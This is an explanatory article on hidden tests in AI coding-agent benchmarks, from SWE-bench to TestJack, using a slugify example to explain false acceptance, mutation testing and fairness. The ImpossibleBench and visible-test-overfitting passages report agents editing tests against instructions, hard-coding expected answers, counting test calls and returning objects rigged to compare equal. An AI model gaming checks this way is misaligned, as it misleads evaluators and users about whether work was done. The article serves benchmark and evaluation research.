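# Hidden tests in AI agent evaluations: rejecting wrong solutions without rejecting right ones

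## How hidden tests grade an agent, and the two ways they can be wrong

A hidden test is an automated check that grades an AI agent's work and that the agent never sees. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code over many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In many benchmarks, the agent gets a written description of a task and submits a result. A program then runs the hidden tests on that result and records a pass or a fail.

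Companies compare models by these scores, and some also use them to judge risk. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company used a coding benchmark to track how autonomously its models could act, as part of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks. The company underestimates its model if the tests fail good work and overestimates the model if they pass bad work. Most of the evidence about such errors comes from coding, where hidden tests are most common and most audited.

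### From a bug report to a pass or a fail

Open-source software projects leave a public record of how they fix bugs, on sites such as GitHub. Somebody files an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. Somebody later submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, often with new tests to show that the change works. If the maintainers approve, they merge it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this record into a benchmark, and many later benchmarks copy its procedure.

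The SWE-bench team gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories (a repository is a project's full set of files) and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files. In each pull request, the changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the rest became the reference solution, which SWE-bench calls the gold patch (a patch is a file that lists changes to code). The team then ran the tests without the reference solution and again with it. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the problem in the issue is fixed. A test that passes both times is a regression test, which checks that the fix has not broken something else. The team discarded every task that had no fail-to-pass test or that would not install and run, which left 2,294 tasks.

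The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The issue text is the specification, meaning everything that the benchmark tells the agent about the task. It includes comments on the issue only up to the moment when work on the pull request began, so that later discussion cannot give the answer away. The agent edits the code and submits a patch, and the grading program does the following:

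1. Restore the repository to its state before the fix, and install it.
2. Add the hidden tests.
3. Apply the agent's patch.
4. Run the tests and log which of them pass.
5. Count the task as solved only if every fail-to-pass test and every regression test passes.

A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and so does a patch that will not apply. A patch does not have to look like the reference solution, because the tests check what the code does when it runs.

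A nearly correct solution gets no credit. Few of the tests check the fix itself: the median SWE-bench task has 51 regression tests and one fail-to-pass test. In 60% of tasks, only one test checks whether the issue is resolved. Some newer benchmarks give partial credit. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) does this with weighted criteria, though some of them are still must-pass.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro

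When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified. Ninety-three software developers had screened 1,699 of the original tasks for vague issues and unfair tests, and the release kept 500 that passed. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark.

By February 2026 the top score on Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes this decision to faulty tests and contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which Deng, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had introduced in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories,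 and 731 of the tasks are public. Its makers added a list of requirements to each issue and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests call. The best model in the original paper solved 43.6% of the public tasks. By July 2026 the best result had risen to 80.3%, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

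The core of the grading stayed the same throughout, with hidden fail-to-pass tests, hidden regression tests, and a human-written reference solution.

### One function, four submissions

Real repositories are too big to show on a page, so a small invented task is more useful for seeing what goes wrong. Websites often turn the title of an article into the last part of its web address, a string that programmers call a slug. Suppose the specification reads:

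> The function `slugify(title)` must return the title in lower case, with each run of non-alphanumeric characters replaced by one hyphen and no hyphen at either end. For example, "Hello World" becomes "hello-world".

Here are four submissions in Python. Each would really bear the name `slugify`; the endings are only there to tell them apart.

```python
import re

# Correct: finds each run with a pattern
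def slugify_pattern(title):
    return re.sub(r"[\W_]+", "-", title.lower()).strip("-")

# Correct: splits the title into words, then joins them
def slugify_words(title):
    spaced = "".join(c if c.isalnum() else " " for c in title.lower())
    return "-".join(spaced.split())

# Wrong: replaces each character separately
def slugify_each(title):
    return re.sub(r"[\W_]", "-", title.lower()).strip("-")

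# Wrong: hard-codes the answer to the example
def slugify_fixed(title):
    return "hello-world"
```

The first two submissions share almost no code, but they return the same output as each other for every input. In the first, `[\W_]` matches any character that is neither a letter nor a digit, and the plus sign makes it match a whole run of such characters. The third is the first without the plus sign, which is an easy mistake to make. The fourth ignores its input.

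Now suppose that the hidden test suite consists of one test, which checks that `slugify("Hello World")` returns "hello-world". All four submissions pass it. The title contains a single space, so replacing each character and replacing each run come to the same thing, and the hard-coded string happens to be the right one. Other titles separate them:

| Title | `slugify_pattern` | `slugify_words` | `slugify_each` | `slugify_fixed` |
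|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello World | hello-world | hello-world | hello-world | hello-world |
| Hello, World | hello-world | hello-world | hello--world | hello-world |
| Top 10 Songs | top-10-songs | top-10-songs | top-10-songs | hello-world |

### Why benchmark makers hide the tests

Real coding agents do write code like `slugify_fixed`. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "visible-test overfitting" and lists it among the ways that agents earn a passing grade without doing the task. Such code branches on sample inputs, expected strings or other details of tests that the agent can see.

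Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents cheat to pass tests. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and altered the tests to contradict the specification, so an honest agent would score zero. The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave the tests unchanged and to stop and report any that looked wrong. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one of the SWE-bench versions. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the exact test input, counted how many times the test had called the function, or returned an object rigged to compare as equal to anything.

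Making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from using subtler tricks. Hiding the files brought the cheating rate close to zero. Some of that drop was inevitable, since an agent can hardly satisfy a contradictory test it has never seen, but the result does show that the cheating depended on access to the tests. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original SWE-bench tasks, while read-only access restored them. A visible test helps an honest agent catch its own mistakes and can supply details missing from the specification. Zhong and colleagues still recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where feasible.

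Hidden tests help only if they check cases the agent hasn't seen. The "Hello World" test doesn't, because the specification includes the same example and its answer. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this sort of cheating, gives the agent most of a problem's test cases and holds back a random 30%, up to ten, without telling the agent that any are missing.

All of this assumes that an agent working honestly from the specification and the visible tests could write a solution that also passes every hidden test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly for its own benchmark. If it is false for some task, hiding that task's tests prevents cheating but also causes honest work to fail.

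### False acceptance and false rejection

Let *C* be the set of implementations that satisfy the specification, and *A* the set that the test suite accepts. A false acceptance is a wrong submission that passes, so it is in *A* but not *C*, while a false rejection is a correct submission that fails, so it is in *C* but not *A*.

- A suite is perfectly strong if *A* ⊆ *C*: everything that it accepts is correct.
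- A suite is perfectly fair if *C* ⊆ *A*: it accepts everything that is correct.

Neither strength nor fairness is useful alone. A suite that rejects every submission is perfectly strong, because *A* is empty, and a suite with no tests is perfectly fair. The aim is to have both, which means *A* = *C*. OpenAI described the same ideal in its February 2026 post, saying that perfect tests would fully verify the required behaviour, ignore unimportant implementation details and resist shortcuts.

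For `slugify`, *C* contains `slugify_pattern`, `slugify_words` and every other correct implementation. All of them must return "hello-world" for the title "Hello World", so the "Hello World" suite accepts them all and is perfectly fair. It is also very weak, because *A* contains `slugify_each`, `slugify_fixed` and any other function that gets this one title right.

Both errors occur in real benchmarks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, warn that a patch can pass every test in a task and still introduce bugs the tests don't cover, so reported scores may be too high. False rejections can make scores too low, and OpenAI gives an example from the original SWE-bench. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that one of its functions accepted an argument called `copy` and then ignored it. An agent could reasonably fix this by making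 the argument work, but the hidden test checks that the function issues a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed, with exact wording. The user's report doesn't mention a warning. The project's developers settled on the message while discussing the pull request, which the agent cannot read.

This kind of mismatch arises because the contributor who wrote the tests wanted to check one existing change and had no reason to allow for other solutions. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) lists typical details that such tests need and a task description can omit: the name of a constant, the path of a module, an exact message. The SWE-bench team saw part of this problem from the start and removed tasks whose tests, when run before the fix, produced errors typical of a missing name, reasoning that no one could guess an arbitrary name. The scikit-learn task passed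 this filter because its mismatch involved a message rather than a name.

Terms vary between papers. Deng and colleagues call a rejected correct solution a "false negative". In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI uses "overly strict tests" for tests that reject correct work and "low-coverage tests" for tests that accept incomplete work.

### Why a finite suite cannot guarantee strength

Suppose the `slugify` suite checked a thousand titles. One extra line in `slugify_pattern` could make it return "oops" for some title outside the thousand, and the function would pass every test but be wrong. The same could happen with a million titles, because there is always another title to get wrong. So *A* always contains something outside *C*. Few people would add such a line on purpose, but ordinary bugs often have a similar effect, where the code works on the inputs its author had in mind and fails on a few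 others.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic version of this argument in *On the reliability of programs*. His university had a machine that multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, which allows 2⁵⁴ different multiplications. At 2¹⁴ multiplications per second, trying them all would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". He added that this limit applies as long as the tester treats the program as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs. Hidden tests mostly treat programs this way, so the limit generally applies to them too.

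The rule has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs can pass a complete test, one input at a time. The multiplier is such a function, though, so having finitely many inputs may not make a complete test practical. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a Virginia Tech report, describes a second exception. If the tester can name a finite set of programs that contains both the submission and a correct program, then finitely many test inputs are enough to establish whether the two are equivalent. If the set contains only the four `slugify` functions, one title is enough. "Rock & Roll" should give "rock-roll", but `slugify_each` gives "rock---roll" and `slugify_fixed` gives "hello-world". Benchmark makers have no such list of the programs an agent might write.

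In 1976 William Howden showed that no computable recipe can pick, for any program, a finite test suite that proves the program correct if it passes. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) recounts how John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out in the 1970s that such a recipe would need two properties. It would have to be reliable, so that a program that passes one suite chosen by the recipe passes all of them. It would also have to be valid, so that for every error in a program, at least one of those suites reveals it. With both properties, a program with an error would fail some suite and therefore every suite, so passing any one of them would prove the program correct. After Howden's result, research on testing turned to practical approximations, such as measuring how much of a program the tests run, or planting faults in it and counting how many the tests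 catch.

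## Strength: tests that reject wrong implementations

OpenAI noted in its July 2026 audit that the tests in a pull request validate one specific change. They can therefore fail other good solutions and pass bad ones. Maintainers read the change themselves, so the tests don't have to catch every wrong way of attempting it, but a benchmark uses them to grade patches that nobody reads.

To resolve an issue in seaborn, a Python plotting library, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values in its inputs x and y. The contributor's test has missing values in both. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's patch that drops the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two end up with different lengths. The patch passes the test but raises an error when only x has missing values.

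### Unrun code and unchecked results

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the weaknesses of inherited tests into coverage gaps, where no test runs the affected code, and semantic blind spots, where the tests run the code but accept a wrong result.

One of their blind spots comes from Django, a web framework. An issue asked for a database password to go to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the reference solution converts the password with `str()`. The hidden test uses the password "secret", which is a string already. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion and passed, although they would fail on a numeric password. The test ran the faulty line, but with an input for which the fault makes no difference. (The issue, at least as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so one could argue about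 how wrong these patches are.)

A worse case comes from DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark whose makers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the faults of inherited ones. A test for one task checks only that one compressed file is smaller than another. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that passes this test by cutting off the end of the compressed data until it is short enough, which leaves an invalid compressed file.

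### Line coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It can reveal code like the shortcut at the top of this version of `slugify`:

```python
def slugify(title):
    if len(title) > 60:
        return title
    return re.sub(r"[\W_]+", "-", title.lower()).strip("-")
```

The "Hello World" test never reaches `return title`, and a coverage tool would report this if it were run on the submission. But benchmark makers usually have only the reference solution to measure. If the reference is `slugify_pattern`, which has no shortcut, its coverage is 100% and the report shows no gap.

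SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the pull request changed, although running the repository's other tests would be an easy way to add coverage. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the test files on 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 (7.8%) broke something that the reference solution did not. One encoded Django's session data in a way that seems incompatible with Django's existing decoder.

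High coverage is weak evidence of strength, though. The "Hello World" test runs every line of `slugify_each` and `slugify_fixed`, and both are wrong.

### Mutation testing

Researchers can find out whether tests check results by planting faults and counting how many the tests detect. A mutant is a copy of the reference solution with one small fault in it, and a test kills the mutant by failing on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills:

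mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants planted

Suppose `slugify_pattern` is the reference, and each mutant deletes one piece of it:

| Version | "Hello World" | "A -- B!" | "snake_case" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | hello-world | a-b | snake-case |
| Without the plus sign | hello-world | a----b | snake-case |
| Without `.lower()` | Hello-World | A-B | snake-case |
| Without `.strip("-")` | hello-world | a-b- | snake-case |
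| Without the underscore in `[\W_]` | hello-world | a-b | snake_case |

The "Hello World" test kills only the mutant without `.lower()`, so its mutation score is 25%. Adding a test that "A -- B!" must give "a-b" raises the score to 75%, and adding a "snake_case" test raises it to 100%. The "A -- B!" test rejects `slugify_each`, which is the mutant without the plus sign, and `slugify_fixed`, which still returns "hello-world". The other correct submission, `slugify_words`, passes all three tests.

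Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the reference, so no fair test can detect them. For example, changing `.strip("-")` to `.strip("-_")` has no effect because no underscores are left to strip by that point. Equivalent mutants lower the score unless someone removes them, and no program can recognise all of them. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study of how to check software written by agents, excludes any mutant that neither the visible nor the hidden tests detect. This is practical, but it also excludes real faults that both sets of tests miss.

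A bad test can also inflate the score. A test that fails every program kills every mutant, so *Who Verifies the Builder?* counts only tests that the reference passes. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule. It asked coding agents to write complete test suites from detailed specifications of 165 open-source applications. Each application has an average of 74 mutants, each made to violate one requirement, and a reference suite that kills them all.

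The best agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote suites that killed 55.5% of the mutants, though 96% of its tests were valid, meaning that the reference implementation passed them. GPT-6 Astra killed 50.1%. Both could write programs from the same specifications that passed about 92% of the reference tests, so they mostly interpreted the specifications correctly. But their tests often lacked the combination of inputs needed to expose a fault. In one application, a command must accept several file paths, and the mutant ignores all but one. A weaker agent tested the command with a single path and missed the fault. A large suite of almost entirely valid tests can still miss about half the faults, so benchmark makers who ask a model for more tests should check which faults those tests can catch.

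### Differential testing against the reference

Differential testing runs the submission and the reference solution on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so nobody has to work out the right answers by hand. Given "A -- B!", `slugify_pattern` returns "a-b" and `slugify_each` returns "a----b", so at least one of them is wrong if the specification allows only one answer.

A difference from the reference's output doesn't always mean that a submission is wrong. Suppose a submission treats only the letters a to z and the digits as alphanumeric, so it turns "Café" into "caf", while the reference returns "café". The specification uses the term "non-alphanumeric" without defining whether it includes é, so the difference alone doesn't show that the submission is wrong.

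UTBoost was an early attempt to apply this idea to SWE-bench. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, ran them on the reference patch and on patches that had passed the original tests, and reviewed differences in the results by hand. They found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them failed the new tests.

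They also found faults in the program that reads test results from the log. For example, it could not handle test names that ran over several lines. It had recorded some tests wrongly in 271 Verified tasks. After both problems were fixed, 169 patches on Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of the original tasks, changed from pass to fail. About a quarter of the entries on the Verified leaderboard changed rank. The two leading agents, which had scored 55% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

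In the study that found the 68 regressions, Wang, Pradel and Liu also compared patches with the reference using their tool, PatchDiff. It finds functions that a patch affects and uses a language model to generate tests that pass under either the patch or the reference but not both. It runs each test 20 times under each version to remove tests with unstable results. Of the 877 passing patches, 29.6% behaved differently from the reference in at least one test.

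For example, with a certain option turned off, the symbolic mathematics library SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating ordinary points that had none. An agent's patch removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the option was off. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. The reference solution correctly raises the error, but the agent's patch accepts the point.

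The researchers then examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. If the sample is typical, about 11% of the passing patches were certainly wrong, and the agents' scores were a little over six points too high. The undecided patches matter more to anyone who wants to automate this judgment. For two thirds of the sample, reviewers who had the issue, both patches and a test that separates them could not tell whether the difference mattered.

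### Property-based tests

A property-based test checks that something holds for many generated inputs, with no list of expected outputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, break such a test into a property, a generator of valid inputs, and an oracle, which decides whether the property holds. Here is one for `slugify`, written with the Python library Hypothesis:

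```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.text())
def test_slug(title):
    slug = slugify(title)
    assert "--" not in slug
    assert slug == slug.strip("-")
    kept = [c for c in title.lower() if c.isalnum()]
    assert [c for c in slug if c.isalnum()] == kept
```

Hypothesis generates titles and tries to find one that breaks an assertion. One such title is "A -- B!", for which `slugify_each` breaks the first assertion and `slugify_fixed` breaks the last. Without the last assertion, `slugify_fixed` would pass for every title, since it always returns "hello-world", which is a well-formed slug. Even with all three assertions, a function that deletes the spaces and returns "helloworld" would pass, because none of them requires a hyphen between words.

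*Code2Bench* (2025), a system that builds benchmarks from real code, combines this method with differential testing. It runs the submission and the reference on the same generated inputs, and the property it checks is that their outputs match. This would catch "helloworld", but it would also fail the submission that turns "Café" into "caf".

The input generator matters as much as the property. A generator that produced only words separated by single spaces would never expose `slugify_each`. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, compares submissions with a reference on random inputs. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that these inputs were too narrow and that the benchmark overstated agents' ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points. They recommend varying the inputs' values, types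 and memory layouts, and making sure that the inputs can affect the output. For instance, the function relu returns zero for every negative number, so a function that always returns zero would pass a relu test that used only negative inputs.

Language models can now write useful property-based tests, though results are mixed. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) surveys earlier work in which the properties were often trivial, such as checking that a function returns the right type, or plainly false. Naziri and colleagues ran two test writers based on language models on ten widely used programs with their own test suites, including compilers and databases, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that others had filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest and fixed 23.

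### Collecting plausible wrong patches

Deleting a plus sign makes a decent mutant for a one-line function, but agents working on real repositories tend to make less mechanical mistakes, such as fixing a bug in only one of the two places it occurs. Another approach is to collect wrong solutions that look right and write tests until the suite rejects them all. For `slugify`, these would be `slugify_each`, `slugify_fixed` and the "helloworld" function, and a test using the single title "A -- B!" rejects all three.

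*Who Verifies the Builder?* fills its pool with faulty programs that agents produced during its own experiments. SWE-ABS has a language model invent them. For each task, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference solution and the existing tests, and writes new tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference, such as exact error messages.
2. A program traces which lines influence the changed code or depend on it. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
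3. GPT-5 writes variants of the reference with subtle faults that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each variant concerns the issue and whether it is in fact equivalent to the reference.
4. GPT-5 writes tests to reject the wrong variants that survive, and relaxes tests that reject the equivalent ones.

Yu and colleagues ran their new tests on 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.78%), while UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

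Most of the gain came from GPT-5's initial tests, which rejected at least one passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests for unrun lines added 8 tasks, and tests aimed at the variants with planted faults added another 53, for a total of 251. The larger gain from planted faults is much as the `slugify` example would suggest.

The 19.78% includes results from tests that Yu and colleagues corrected by hand. They inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 of them required something specific to the reference solution. The automatic method by itself therefore produced unfair tests for about a tenth of the tasks, despite two steps meant to prevent this. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15%.

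SWE-Bench Pro's tests were no stronger than Verified's. At the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Yu and colleagues reported that the new tests rejected patches that had passed the original tests in 97 of 150 sampled Pro tasks. The average score dropped by 16.5 points on Pro, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The best agent had solved only 45.9% of Pro at the time, so a benchmark can be hard for agents and still accept many wrong patches.

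### Auditing each submission: TestJack

SWE-ABS writes its tests before it sees any submission, so it can catch only mistakes that GPT-5 anticipates. TestJack, from October 2026, starts from the submission. An auditing agent, running GPT-5.5, splits the specification into separate requirements and looks for one that the submission violates. It checks which branches of the submitted code the official tests never run, and it looks for hard-coded answers. Then it tries to write what Yao and colleagues call a witness test, which must meet three conditions:

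- it checks a requirement of the task;
- the reference solution passes it;
- the submission fails it.

The last two conditions alone would amount to plain differential testing, which could reject the submission that returns "caf". To prevent this, the first condition requires a second agent to review each test against the specification, without inferring requirements from the reference, and discard tests of behaviour the specification doesn't require.

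Deciding what the task requires is the hard part. If the auditor can quote a sentence of the specification that states the requirement, TestJack treats it as explicit and counts every submission that fails the test as wrong. For `slugify`, "no hyphen at either end" is explicit, but keeping the é in "Café" is at most implicit. When a requirement isn't explicit, TestJack checks how many other models skip it. A model skips a requirement if most of its passing submissions for the task fail the test. If more than half of the models skip it, TestJack treats the specification as unclear and doesn't reject the submissions. Otherwise, it treats the requirement as one a reader could have worked out and rejects the submissions that fail.

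Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may skip a clear requirement, perhaps because training never rewarded them for behaviour that no test checks. When that happens, the rule lets incorrect solutions pass. The rule also requires comparing several models, but for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro the team ran only GPT-5.6 Sol, twice per task.

They audited 4,487 submissions that had passed their benchmarks' own tests:

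| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Found wrong | Share | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

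Four fifths of the rejections come from DeepSWE, so the overall 34.4% mostly reflects that benchmark. The 7.6% for Verified is well below the 19.78% from SWE-ABS. The patches came from different agents, and TestJack's rejections must be based on a requirement in the specification, but it is hard to say how much each difference contributes to the gap. Yao and colleagues also ran SWE-ABS on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. It found only 10% of the violations that TestJack found, and TestJack confirmed about half of SWE-ABS's rejections.

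Fully auditing every submission is expensive, so the team tried auditing up to three submissions per task and running the resulting tests on all the others. This recovered 72% of the violations at 15% of the cost. But it also rejected many submissions that the full audit had cleared, and only 49% of its rejections matched the full audit's. The team attributes this mainly to unclear specifications. A test that provides reasonable evidence against one submission can be unfair when used to grade all of them.

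### An agent that does nothing must fail

The easiest way to check a test suite's strength is to run it on an empty submission. If the task is to change something, that submission should fail. SWE-bench ensures this by including at least one test in every task that fails before the fix. Suppose `slugify` initially returns its title unchanged. A suite that tested only the title "hello" would pass an empty submission.

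Some benchmarks give credit to agents that do nothing. In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer-service representative, and some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow to be changed. The agent should refuse, which leaves the booking database unchanged, but an agent that returns empty responses also leaves it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. A stronger test would look for evidence that the agent had understood the rule.

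This check is only a minimum requirement, since `slugify_fixed` does something and is still wrong. But the check takes only one run per task and identifies tests that pass without any work, which is why TestJack runs the official tests on the untouched repository.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

All these methods compare a submission with a reference or a specification. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, instead reports the judgments of software maintainers. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although all 47 had been merged. METR therefore scaled the agents' results so that the human rate counts as 100%. On that scale,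 the maintainers accepted the agents' patches at a rate about 24 percentage points below the automated test score and would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Weak tests don't explain all of that gap. Maintainers rejected some patches mainly for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and a patch can have these faults and still meet the specification. The agents also had one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and METR says explicitly that it is not claiming a basic limit on what agents can do. The rejections that bear on the strength of the tests are those where a patch passed every test but did not fix the issue or broke other code, and the maintainers found cases of both.

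### Proofs instead of tests

Stronger tests still check a finite number of cases. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that benchmarks should therefore also ask for proofs. One reason they give is that a program that fails on a fraction ε of inputs still passes *k* random tests with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. If one random title in 10,000 contains an underscore, the `slugify` mutant that mishandles underscores would survive a thousand random tests about 90% of the time. A test writer can catch it with one test, but only if they think of underscores.

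One proposal is to give each task a formal specification, which states mathematically what the code must do for every input. The agent submits its code with a proof that the code meets the specification, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects the proof. The agent must find the proof, but the checker only verifies each step, so the method works even for properties that no program could decide in general.

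To show that this could apply to real software, they wrote formal specifications for six bugs from SWE-bench repositories, chosen from about twenty attempts. In each case the repository's tests had accepted the faulty code, while the specification rejects it and accepts the fix. One bug was in a SymPy function that should list the derangements of a sequence, meaning the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. The code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the sequence itself, which makes no difference if the sequence is already sorted. But given [1, 0], it accepts [1, 0] as a derangement of itself.

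Amrollahi and colleagues' experiments on existing Lean benchmarks are less persuasive. On Verina, a set of 189 small tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code that passed the tests and proved it correct in 15% of tasks. In another 60%, the code passed but the model could not prove it right or wrong. It proved no passing program wrong, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the undecided programs are probably correct. So the experiment measured how well early-2026 models wrote proofs, and gave no evidence that the tests were accepting bad code.

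The main objection is that a proof shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification may be incomplete. The derangement specification requires that anything the function accepts have no element in its original place. It doesn't require the function to accept every derangement, so a function that rejects everything provably satisfies it, and the proof could be written in Lean. Amrollahi and colleagues left this requirement out on purpose because they wanted to target one bug, but a benchmark that omitted it by accident would certify useless code. Also, SWE-bench code is in Python, and a proof about a Lean model of that code holds for the Python only if the model is accurate.

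They reply that a specification is easier to review than a test suite because it states the intended behaviour exactly and in one place. This seems right for derangements and `slugify`, but it is less clear for an issue like the seaborn one, where much of the work is deciding what the user wanted. A reviewer can at least apply this section's methods to a specification by looking for wrong programs that satisfy it. The function that rejects everything is one such program. Similarly, the three assertions about slugs would allow "helloworld", even if someone proved that the program satisfied them.

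## Fairness: when a test follows from the specification

Useful hidden tests check cases the agent hasn't seen. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, state what a benchmark may fairly keep from the agent: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be".

If a specification requires a program to handle all valid JSON, a common text format for data, benchmark makers can test the program on any valid JSON input, however unusual. But if the specification requires support only for JSON and CSV, a test that also requires YAML, a third format, adds a requirement. Similarly, if the specification requires only that the program log an error, a test that accepts just one exact wording of the message adds a requirement.

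Du and colleagues built Relic, a system that coordinates teams of AI agents, and evaluated it on CooperBench, a benchmark about adding related features to the same code. In one CooperBench task, the specification covers JSON and CSV, but the tests also require YAML. In another, the specification names a parameter `compress` but the tests use `compression`, so an agent that follows the specification exactly will fail. Du and colleagues call mismatches like these definite defects, and use "specification ambiguity" for a task whose specification allows several behaviours but whose tests accept only one.

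Relic's ranking depended on which tasks its team excluded. With no tasks excluded, Relic scored 63.0%, half a point behind the best competing system. It led by 0.9 points after the team excluded tasks with definite defects, and by 4.7 points, at 79.1%, after the team excluded every task its audit had flagged. Many of the individual complaints look sound, but a team auditing a benchmark it competes on has a reason to exclude tasks too readily.

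### What the `slugify` specification settles

The `slugify` specification asks for lower case, one hyphen per run of non-alphanumeric characters, and none at either end. Here are three possible hidden tests, each of which checks something that it doesn't mention:

```python
def test_empty_title():
    assert slugify("") == ""

def test_accented_letter():
    assert slugify("Café") == "café"

def test_word_splitter():
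    from slugs import _words
    assert _words("Hello World") == ["hello", "world"]
```

`test_empty_title` is fair because the specification implies the answer. Its rule covers every title, and an empty title has no characters to change, so the result must be empty. Raising an error or returning "untitled" would break the rule, though a programmer might prefer either because an empty slug makes a poor web address. The title "!!!" must also produce an empty slug, because its single run of non-alphanumeric characters becomes one hyphen, and the rule doesn't allow a hyphen at the end.

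`test_accented_letter` is the "Café" case from differential testing, where the specification leaves open whether é is alphanumeric. Programmers use "alphanumeric" in two senses, and both appear a few lines apart in Python's *gh-69929*, a change to the language's documentation. One sense, that of `str.isalnum`, includes letters from any alphabet, while the other is limited to ASCII, which has no accented letters.

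Django's users have had this argument about its own `slugify` function. The documentation used to describe the function as keeping alphanumerics. In *document slugify limitations*, a ticket on the project's bug tracker, Korobov objected that Python counts the Cyrillic word "вася" as alphanumeric, but the function didn't treat it as documented. One developer suggested changing "alphanumerics" to "ASCII alphanumerics". Another replied that this would still be wrong, because the function turns "Māori" into "maori".

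`test_accented_letter` is therefore unfair to a submission that returns "caf". A test that accepted the answer under either sense would be fair, and would still reject a submission that returned "caf-". Neither sense allows "cafe", which Django's approach would give, because the rule never replaces one letter with another.

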